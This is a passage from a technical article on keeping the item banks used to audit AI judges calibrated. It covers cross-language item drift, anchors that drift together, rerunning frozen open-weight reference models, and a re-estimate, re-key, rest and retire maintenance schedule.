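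The items' difficulty ranking was fairly stable across languages, with an average correlation of about 0.5, but the correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1. Dhar and colleagues also tested whether individual items had become easier or harder relative to the rest. Compared with English, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly, and the chance of a correct answer on those items changed by roughly 38 percentage points on average.

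The quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least served as anchors to put two languages on one scale. The percentages therefore depend partly on the assumption that those items are stable. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with translation. Still, shifts this large are a good reason to treat a translated item as a new item. Items selected by difficulty alone also carried over better between languages than items selected by both difficulty and discrimination. On MMLU, when items were selected in one language and used to rank models in another, the rankings correlated with the full set's at 0.88 for difficulty alone and 0.78 for both.

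### When all the anchors drift together

If every anchor becomes 0.5 easier, the median change is −0.5 and the robust z of every anchor is zero. No test that compares the anchors with one another can detect this, because their relative difficulties have not changed. The analyst will conclude that the judges have improved by 0.5.

Anchors could all drift together if a whole file of them leaked, if the scoring software became more lenient about everything, or if developers trained their models on many similar items. Using more anchors won't help if they share the same problem.

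Better linking methods will not rule out drift common to all the items. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe how the Duolingo English Test can update tens of thousands of items every quarter. Their method gives less weight to anchors that disagree with the others and removes the worst tenth, repeating this up to five times. It requires the anchors to stay the same as a group, though individual anchors can change. They validated it by showing that its difficulties correlate at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of the whole year. This correlation is good evidence that the shortcut reproduces the larger calculation, but both could contain the same shared drift.

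The auditor therefore needs something from outside the anchor set, such as items that no judge has seen. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing (2020)* includes a supply of them in its simulations of continuous monitoring. The pool has 500 items, the procedure replaces any that seem to have changed, and at least five are always unused.

### Rerunning a frozen reference model

Auditors can also download an open-weight model, store it with its prompt, settings and software, and run it on the anchors at every audit. People learn and forget between tests, but the stored model's ability stays the same. If its score changes by more than its usual variation between runs, the cause must be the items, the scoring or the set-up.

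The auditor should also save the model's answers. Rescoring them tests only the scoring rule, while rerunning the model also tests the item wording and the software. If the frozen model's saved answers scored 70% in March and 76% when rescored in September, the scoring has become more lenient, which probably explains some of the current judge's improvement.

A frozen model doesn't reveal leaks, because it can't learn a leaked item. It also doesn't reveal outdated keys, because it goes on giving the answers that were right when its developers trained it. These are the patterns to expect from each cause of a rising score:

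| Cause | Current judge on old anchors | Frozen model on old anchors | Current judge on fresh items, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge has improved | Rises | No change | Rises |
| The anchors have leaked | Rises | No change | No change |
| The scoring is more lenient | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The judge repeats outdated answers that match old keys | Rises | No change | No change |

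Leaks and outdated keys produce the same pattern, so the auditor has to check the keys to tell them apart. A judge that has learned the general pattern of the items will still look like one that has improved.

The main difficulty with fresh items is that they may be harder than the old ones, and frozen models can also help estimate the difference. Suppose a frozen model gets 70% of the old anchors right and 60% of the fresh items. The fresh items are then about 0.44 logits harder, so a judge that gets 90% of the old anchors right should get about 85% of the fresh ones. If it gets only 76%, it may have seen the old anchors or learned their outdated answers. But with 200 items in each set, this shortfall is only about 1.7 standard errors. Using several frozen models from different developers would give a more precise estimate of the difference in difficulty.

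The auditor has to keep a copy of the model's weights, because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same, as one did within two months.

### A maintenance schedule

The best-documented maintenance rules come from licensing examinations with many candidates. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* describes checking each item after several hundred candidates have answered it. If the item's difficulty changes moderately in the same direction in two successive item pools, the examiners replace the old difficulty value with the average of the two new ones. If it changes a lot, they withdraw the item at once.

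An auditor with a dozen judges can't follow that rule, because the estimates are too noisy. For AI judges, it makes more sense to act on events than on small changes in difficulty:

| Action | When to take it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate | Several hundred judges have answered the item and its difficulty has changed moderately twice in the same direction | Average the two new estimates |
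| Re-key | The facts or rules behind the key have changed, or strong judges start to disagree with it | Have an expert answer the item without seeing the old key, then rescore all saved answers |
| Rest | The item has moved unusually far and nobody knows why | Leave it out of the link and check its key, its wording and who has received it |
| Retire | The item has leaked, experts can't agree on its key, or nearly every judge gets it right | Replace it with a fresh item of the same kind |

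The auditor should run the frozen models at every audit and whenever the scoring software changes, and use fresh items for each new version of the judge. Checking all the anchor keys yearly is also sensible, because a judge with outdated knowledge will agree with an outdated key and the error will go unnoticed.

Re-estimating an item's difficulty is the wrong response to a leak. The item would look calibrated again, but the new estimate would be too low for judges that haven't seen the item and too high for those that have. After changing an item's answer key, the auditor should treat the item as new and not use it to link to earlier results, unless there are saved answers to rescore.

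An item rested for a year can become useful again for human judges, because they may forget it. But resting a leaked item only prevents further exposure while the auditor investigates, since the item may still be in the next AI model's training data.

The auditor should link each audit directly to a fixed reference point where possible, as Jewsbury and colleagues link every quarter to one reference quarter. If the auditor links each quarter only to the one before, the errors accumulate. With an independent error of 0.1 logits per link, a comparison across four years of quarterly audits would have an error of 0.4 logits. A direct link requires some of the original anchors to remain in use, so the auditor should replace anchors a few at a time and give the outgoing and incoming ones to the same judges at least once.
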